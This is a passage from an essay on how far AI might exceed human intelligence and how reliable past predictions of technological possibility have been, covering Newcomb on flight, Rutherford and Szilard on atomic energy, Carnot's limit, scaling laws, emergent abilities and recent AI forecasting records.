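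Jaegle and a colleague (2022) make the related argument that success at a task is a property of an agent and its context together, where context includes language, technology and other agents. They argue that good performance in one context generally won't carry over to another. The explorers who starved beside Cooper Creek, for example, had been competent in Melbourne.

Bostrom's 2009 piece for Edge is still a good reply. He wrote that all our inventions and theories "have gone through the birth canal of the human intellect", and that this intellect may be the main limit on how fast civilization develops. A chimpanzee with a library and a laboratory would not become a chemist. Tools explain why people today can do more than people 50,000 years ago, but the ability to make and use such tools is part of what separates people from apes. An AI that is better at making and using tools could gain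 from both the tools and its greater ability. Language models already search the web and run programs, so tool use no longer distinguishes humans from machines.

The comparison with AI-assisted humans also depends on the human adding something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed and expect few important tasks to be like this. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan divides the limits on human performance into three kinds: computational, as in chess; intrinsic, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. On this view, machines should far outperform people only where the limit is computational.

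Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. AI should not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people already forecast such events nearly as accurately as chance allows. Scott Alexander objected that humans evolving on the savannah were under no pressure to become as good at forecasting as possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they never meant a biological limit, since better polls and training also improve human forecasts. They argue that teams of experts with simple programs can extract nearly all the information in the data.

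Arithmetic partly supports them. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event really has a 70% chance, someone who says 70% will average 0.21 over many such events, and nobody can do better without more information. Someone who says 60% will average 0.22. So once forecasters are roughly right, their scores can improve only slightly. But a small improvement can be worth a lot of money. A trader who knows that the chance is 70% can pay 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average, for an average return of 17% per trade. A slight advantage in capability may therefore lead to a large advantage in power.

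Early evidence on persuasion goes against Narayanan and Kapoor. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This isn't quite a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and they had already objected to an earlier test that used donations, because people often give to charity willingly. Still, canvassers raise money for a living, and if humans were close to the limit of persuasion, AI should not be able to raise nearly three times as much.

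### A single pair of species

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is also a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, looks at other species of different intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards or reshape the forest to suit themselves, and leopards sometimes kill them. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which cleverer animals dominate.

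If so, humans probably dominate chimpanzees because they crossed a divide that no other species has crossed, not simply because they are cleverer. There may be another divide between us and a future AI. The author can think of several candidates but sees no reason to be 90% confident that there is one.

One commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. That is an exaggeration, but humans did gain most of their power long after they evolved their brains. Another commenter points out that the cleverer side doesn't always win. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly can't steer will beat any opponent sensible enough to swerve.

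In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use comparisons among humans instead. They argue that groups have repeatedly exploited fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, so an AI strongly superior on only one or two dimensions might gain a decisive advantage. In 1532, for example, the conquistador Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. The Spaniards had steel, horses and local allies, and European diseases had already weakened the empire, so they need not have been cleverer than the Incas to succeed.

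Narayanan and Kapoor are right that tools can create a huge imbalance of power between equally intelligent groups. Such cases are more common than pairs of species like humans and chimpanzees, and they weaken the link between intelligence and power. But for the same reason, an AI could be dangerous without being as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees.

### Whether intelligence is one scale

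In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that intelligence lies on a single line. Everyone who argues about where Einstein belongs on that line assumes it exists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They argue that any single score is arbitrary because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them.

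Suppose one system scores 90 at proving theorems and 20 at handling objects, while another scores 50 and 70. If both tasks count equally, the second system has the higher average, 60 to 55. If theorems count for three-quarters of the total, the first averages 72.5 and the second 55, and neither weighting is more correct.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI intelligence strange, because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. For example, an image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think such mistakes don't prove that AI generally lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans do. They also think a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove general intelligence. They expect AI to become very capable without ever going through a stage where it is much like a human overall.

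The results from 2026 mostly fit this description. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that few mathematicians could solve outside their own fields. In the same month, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The same model scored 99.9% when it was run with different software that managed its context in ways OpenAI had designed. Jaegle would expect this, since only the agent's context changed.

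AI agents are similarly uneven at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

However, AI's weak spots change. When the ARC Prize Foundation released those puzzles in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Anyone who had then called them a lasting human strength would have been mostly wrong within six months. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds are built differently from AI. That may be true, but it is hard to test unless someone names the advantages beforehand.

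Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument only partly weakens the idea of superintelligence. If one system is better than another at every task, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which requires some agreement about which domains are of interest but no single scale. Their argument does rule out measuring the distance. Nobody can say that an AI is three times as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, because no common unit applies to all three.

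Even the human lead over chimpanzees isn't complete. A chimpanzee climbs better than any person, and those in Herrmann and colleagues' study were much better than toddlers at raking in food with a stick. Humans came to control the chimpanzees' forests because they were far ahead in the few abilities that mattered. Chess programs have been far better than us at chess for twenty years, but that ability gives them no control over anything. A comparable lead in persuasion, breaking into computers or designing weapons would be much more dangerous, even if the AI still made obvious mistakes in recognizing images.

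## How well people have predicted what is possible

Nobody can measure how far above us an AI might end up, so people who argue about it have to rely on their sense of what is possible. Past predictions give some idea of how reliable that sense is. In a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided failed predictions into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, a vital fact is still undiscovered, and the forecaster doesn't allow for the possibility that it exists. Thinking harder could have helped in the first case, but in the second the forecaster could only have been less confident.

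### Newcomb and the flying machine

Clarke's example of a failure of nerve is Simon Newcomb, one of the leading American astronomers of his time. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes an article of 22 October 1903 in which Newcomb asked how the owner of an aeroplane could ever stop without falling "a dead mass". The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. Newcomb reprinted the article in his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, according to its preface.

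Newcomb's main argument is that a flying machine's weight grows faster than its wing area. If every dimension is doubled, the machine weighs eight times as much, but its wings have only four times the area. Newcomb imagines a watchmaker's model that can carry one button. If the model weighs a quarter as much as the button, its wings can support 1.25 buttons in all. A machine twice as large weighs as much as two buttons, and its wings can support five, so it can carry three. At five times the original size, the machine weighs as much as 31.25 buttons, which is all its wings can support, so it can carry nothing.

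The arithmetic is correct, but lift grows with the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can support eight times the weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb himself writes earlier in the same chapter that a tilted surface can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough.

He thought the speed would make landing impossible. He considered tilting the wings up further as the machine slowed, and objected that this would increase the resistance of the air. Pilots land in roughly this way, because the tilt supports the plane at a lower speed and the resistance helps it to slow down. Newcomb also thought that any engine failure would be fatal, although Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand flights in gliders in the 1890s, with no engine at all. (The last one killed him.)

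In the *McClure's* article *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb said an inventor would need a metal so light that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton, yet so rigid that the sheet would be as stiff as a board. Aluminium comes close on weight, at about 1.1 tonnes, but a sheet that thin would flop. The Wrights instead got stiffness from the structure, by stretching cloth over wooden frames and bracing one wing against another with struts and wire. They also used a petrol engine, while Newcomb had discussed only steam and electricity.

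Newcomb nevertheless wrote that the impossibility of flying long distances with known materials, machines and forces was as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He had found problems with the designs he could think of and drawn a conclusion about all possible designs. He had conceded to Alexander Graham Bell that his argument about size applied only to machines built on the same model.

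Clarke says all the basic facts of aeronautics were available to Newcomb. That is fair for lift and landing, but the Wrights discovered in 1901 that the published figures for lift were badly wrong, so Newcomb also lacked some of the facts. The Wrights tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel to get better figures. Newcomb was also quite bold about facts not yet discovered. The 1903 article, as Today in Science History quotes it, says the twentieth century would "quite likely" reveal natural forces that would let people fly between continents faster than a bird. In the book he wrote only that this was "not impossible". By then the Wrights had flown 24 miles, though few people believed it.

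Newcomb's general reasoning was better than his conclusion about flight. He objected to the argument that because we have seen many wonders, nothing is impossible, especially when people have long sought a particular wonder without finding it. In the *McClure's* article he applied similar scepticism to a party that Congress had paid to make rain in Texas by setting off dynamite in the sky. He was right about the rainmaking, but collections of failed predictions leave it out.

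### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. According to *The Times*, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he accepted that a proton might set off a reaction that released much more energy than the proton supplied, but said that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way.

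*Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the journal *Nature*'s report of the meeting, describes the experiments behind this judgement. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms using a machine they built to accelerate protons with up to 700,000 volts. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts. However, only about one in a hundred million protons splits an atom at an energy of half a million electronvolts, so the beam uses about three million times as much energy as the reactions release.

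Rutherford was right about proton beams. Whether he was wrong about atomic power depends on which report of his words is accurate. In one, he spoke only of the means and knowledge then available, which makes the statement true. In another, he thought scientists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. He later recalled that soon afterwards, while crossing a street, he thought of an element that would split when it absorbed one neutron and give off two. If each of these neutrons split another atom, the number of splits would double at every step. After eighty steps the chain would have split about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium, without anyone supplying more neutrons.

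Szilard knew of no element that would do this. As the Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out, he applied for a patent in 1934, but chemists did not discover nuclear fission until late 1938. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium.

In March 1934, Szilard sent Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of the General Electric Company, some pages of an H. G. Wells novel about atomic energy (correspondence with the General Electric Company, 1934). He suggested that writers might be better than scientists at forecasting what industry would do with the new physics. He wrote that physicists had conclusive arguments that nobody could create such sources of energy at present, but that he was not sure "whether they do not miss the point". That summer the company turned down his proposal to use neutrons to make radioactive substances for medicine.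 Its laboratory thought the process was hopelessly inefficient, and Szilard replied that it was at least ten million times as efficient as the laboratory had estimated.

Szilard very nearly predicted the reactor and the atomic bomb, which Clarke thought no scientist could have done. He asked what property an undiscovered process would need and whether any known law ruled it out. But this method finds possibilities without showing which are real. If uranium gave off fewer than one neutron per split, Szilard's idea would have been just as clever, but uranium could not have sustained a chain reaction.

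According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin believes that Rutherford also foresaw atomic energy and deliberately played it down because he feared a new weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous dismissal of atomic energy was not a failure of imagination. *Nature*'s report describes the neutron as a promising tool for research, but this does not show that Rutherford planned to mislead the public.

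Clarke's other main example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Clarke excuses him, saying that nobody could have imagined the spectroscope, the instrument that proved him wrong. Yet much of the evidence already existed when Comte wrote. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight two decades earlier, and chemists knew that different salts give flames different colours. Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff did not explain the connection between the lines and the colours until 1859.

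### Whether anyone can predict future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that such ignorance is unavoidable. His target was historicism, his name for the view that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its next stages. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which runs as follows:

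1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper supports this step by saying that if knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will only learn tomorrow. Someone who predicted the theory of relativity in full detail in 1890 would have had to state it, and so would have discovered it that year.

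This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but forecasters often need to predict much less. Mises Wire gives the example of television, which people foresaw without knowing how to build one. Scientists can also sometimes predict a discovery in some detail. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict an element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of 5.9. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density of 5.9.

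Popper could reply that the new knowledge was Mendeleev's prediction, and that nobody had predicted it. But if every successful prediction counts as present knowledge, the second step of Popper's argument becomes true by definition and no longer shows that the future of science is hard to foresee. The argument also allows for predictions of capability. Someone can have good reason to think that a machine will be able to translate Portuguese within five years without knowing how it will do so.

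### Counting the failed optimists

According to Clarke's First Law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says it is impossible is very probably wrong. This is partly because claims of impossibility are easier to refute. A single flight refutes the claim that flight is impossible, but no number of failures refutes the claim that it is possible, because a later attempt might succeed. A collection of refuted predictions will therefore contain many claims of impossibility and few claims of possibility, regardless of which group of forecasters had better judgement.

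Optimistic predictions can be proved wrong when they include dates. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but they still can't.

Fusion power is even further behind predictions. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got 3.15 million joules from a fusion reaction that it started with 2.05 million joules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 300 million joules from the grid, and no fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

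A fairer test uses predictions recorded before the results were known. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80% of those in computers and communications had. So technological forecasters have often been too optimistic, and their accuracy has varied greatly by field.

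### What theory can rule out

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. Nobody had yet stated the law of conservation of energy, so the academy was relying on a long record of failure, much as Newcomb did with flight. In the 250 years since, no one has built a working perpetual-motion machine. The academy also stopped accepting solutions to the three ancient geometry problems that Newcomb mentions, including squaring the circle, and mathematicians later proved that all three are impossible with ruler and compasses.

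Theory can be a better guide to what is possible than a record of failures. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found a limit on every engine that turns heat into work. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T<sub>h</sub> and releases the rest at temperature T<sub>c</sub> can turn at most 1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub> of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600°C and surroundings at 27°C, the limit is 1 − 300/873, or about 66%.

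The proof does not depend on how the engine works. Suppose an ideal engine, which can also run backwards, turns 100 joules of heat into 60 joules of work, and an inventor claims to get 70. We could use 60 of the inventor's 70 joules to run the ideal engine backwards, which would take 40 joules of heat from the cold side and return 100 to the hot side. The inventor's engine releases only 30 joules to the cold side, so together the engines would take 10 joules of heat from the cold side and turn all of it into work, with no other effect. A ship with such engines could cross the ocean by cooling the sea. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, and nobody has found an exception.

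Carnot could not have foreseen the jet engine, but his limit on the efficiency of heat engines applies to it. The speed of light sets a similar limit. Physicists don't know what equipment people will use to send messages in a thousand years, but they can say that a message to the nearest star will take more than four years to arrive.

Some limits that seem to come from theory are weaker because they rest only on known mechanisms. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had almost certainly not shone for 500 million years, because no known source of energy could have kept it going that long. He added that there might be unknown sources, and nuclear fusion turned out to be one. Newcomb relied on known mechanisms in the same way with flight, whereas Carnot's limit follows from a law that also covers mechanisms nobody has thought of.

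A few physical limits like Carnot's apply to minds. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a small amount of heat, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. A common rough estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the same power would allow about 7,000 times as many operations. The known limits of physics therefore don't rule out minds far beyond the human level, though this calculation doesn't show that anyone can build such a computer or how much more intelligent it would be.

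### What scaling laws forecast

Language models have given researchers many chances to predict what a mind-like system will be able to do. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its average error, or loss, by taking the probability it gave to each correct token and averaging the negative logarithms. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 models:

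Loss = 1.69 + 406/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 411/D<sup>0.28</sup>

N is the number of connection strengths in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 70 billion connection strengths and 1.4 trillion training tokens should have a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many of each, which takes about a hundred times as much computing, the loss should fall to 1.81. This means the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

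Forecasts of a model's loss have worked well. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. But nobody can tell from a loss of, say, 1.81 whether a model will be able to add numbers or write a sonnet. The same report describes a test in which models judge whether a bet was a good decision given what the person knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

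### Abrupt skills and all-or-nothing scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks at which small models failed and large ones suddenly succeeded. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This is very different from the philosophers' meaning, under which even an unlimited reasoner might fail to predict what emerges.

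*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the second largest, so part of the apparent jump may come from having no results for sizes in between.

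Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo suggested another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then the chance of success is p<sup>10</sup>:

| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
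|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80% still fails a ten-step task nearly nine times out of ten. When the rate per step then rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 35% to 90%. How long a fourteen-step recipe for arrows would last among the foragers of Tierra del Fuego depended on the same arithmetic.

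In the addition results, if every answer had four digits and the model was equally and independently likely to get each one right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of 32%, 53% and 95%. Per-digit accuracy then rose by about 19 points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 11 points per doubling after that, so the apparent jump becomes a slight slowdown. These figures are only illustrative, because real models' mistakes in different digits aren't independent.

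Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

The abruptness still matters when a task really is all-or-nothing. A bank, for example, has no use for a program that gets 95% of the digits in an account number right. On such tasks, a model can become useful quite suddenly even though its underlying skill improves steadily. But someone who knows the model's success rate per step can anticipate this.

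Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers doubt that the scoring explanation covers every case. In 2024, for example, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Looking inside a network may give earlier warning of a new ability than any test score. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It first memorized the training examples, and much later it suddenly began to get new sums right. The researchers examined its connections and found that it had learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle. They could also see this mechanism growing gradually long before the network's answers to new sums improved. But they knew what to measure only after they had worked out the finished mechanism,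 and nobody has done that for most of what a large language model can do.

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for findings more like this one. They think researchers should show both a jump in scores and that the network has formed a simpler internal description of the problem that helps it succeed. They also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many problems with a few reusable ideas. On this view, a calculator is capable but not intelligent, and they think language models have so far shown capability at best. They may be right about how the models work, but a forecaster only needs to predict capability.

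### Attempts to forecast particular skills

Researchers have since tried to predict skills more directly. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared about a hundred publicly available models. They found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in the models' test scores, and that some supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against these factors. This let them predict larger models' scores from those of smaller ones.

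In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task they were failing. The ability then appeared in smaller models than usual, and with more training examples it appeared in even smaller ones. By extending this pattern, they could in some cases predict whether an ability would appear in a model trained with up to four times as much computation. That is enough to help a developer plan the next model, but not to predict much further ahead.

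In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment could also change the trend. So developers can predict some skills from smaller models, but they can't always tell beforehand which ones.

### Forecasts and results

People also forecast AI scores by judgement. In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how the best systems would do on four tests by June 2022. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with excellent forecasting records whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

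| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects, June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Recognizing actions in videos, June 2022 | 73% | 75% |
| Recognizing deliberately altered images, June 2022 | 70% | 67% |
| Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 9% chance (experts), 2% (top forecasters) | Reached in July 2025 |

The largest errors were all underestimates of how well language models would do mathematics or answer exam questions. The other two forecasts were close. The institute's forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to become cheap sooner than it did, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general.

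More recent forecasts have also been low. The institute's experts gave a median forecast of 14% for the best score on a hard coding test in 2026, but a model has already scored 33%. The institute warns that the two figures may be for different sets of problems. Still, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent test results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

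In November 2024, after seeing some of the hardest problems in the new FrontierMath test, the mathematician Terence Tao said he expected them to resist AI for at least several years. The best models then solved under 2% of the full set. When Epoch AI added a still harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 98%, and QbitAI reported that it then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. The two Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the test after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 had shrunk from 50 problems to 43. But these changes are too small to explain the rise.

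The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on the ARC Prize Foundation's interactive puzzles was even faster, and Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30% in July. But people choose such tests because current models fail them, and developers then work hard on them, so a fast rise on a famous test may overstate how fast AI is improving at everything else.

Forecasts that expected progress too soon have more often been about whole jobs or activities. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. Programs became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also choose which scans to do, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result.

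In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic was still claiming only that AI wrote "more than 80%" of its own code, and few companies had probably adopted AI coding faster. Amodei was right that AI would write more of the code, but his date seems to have been at least eight months too early.
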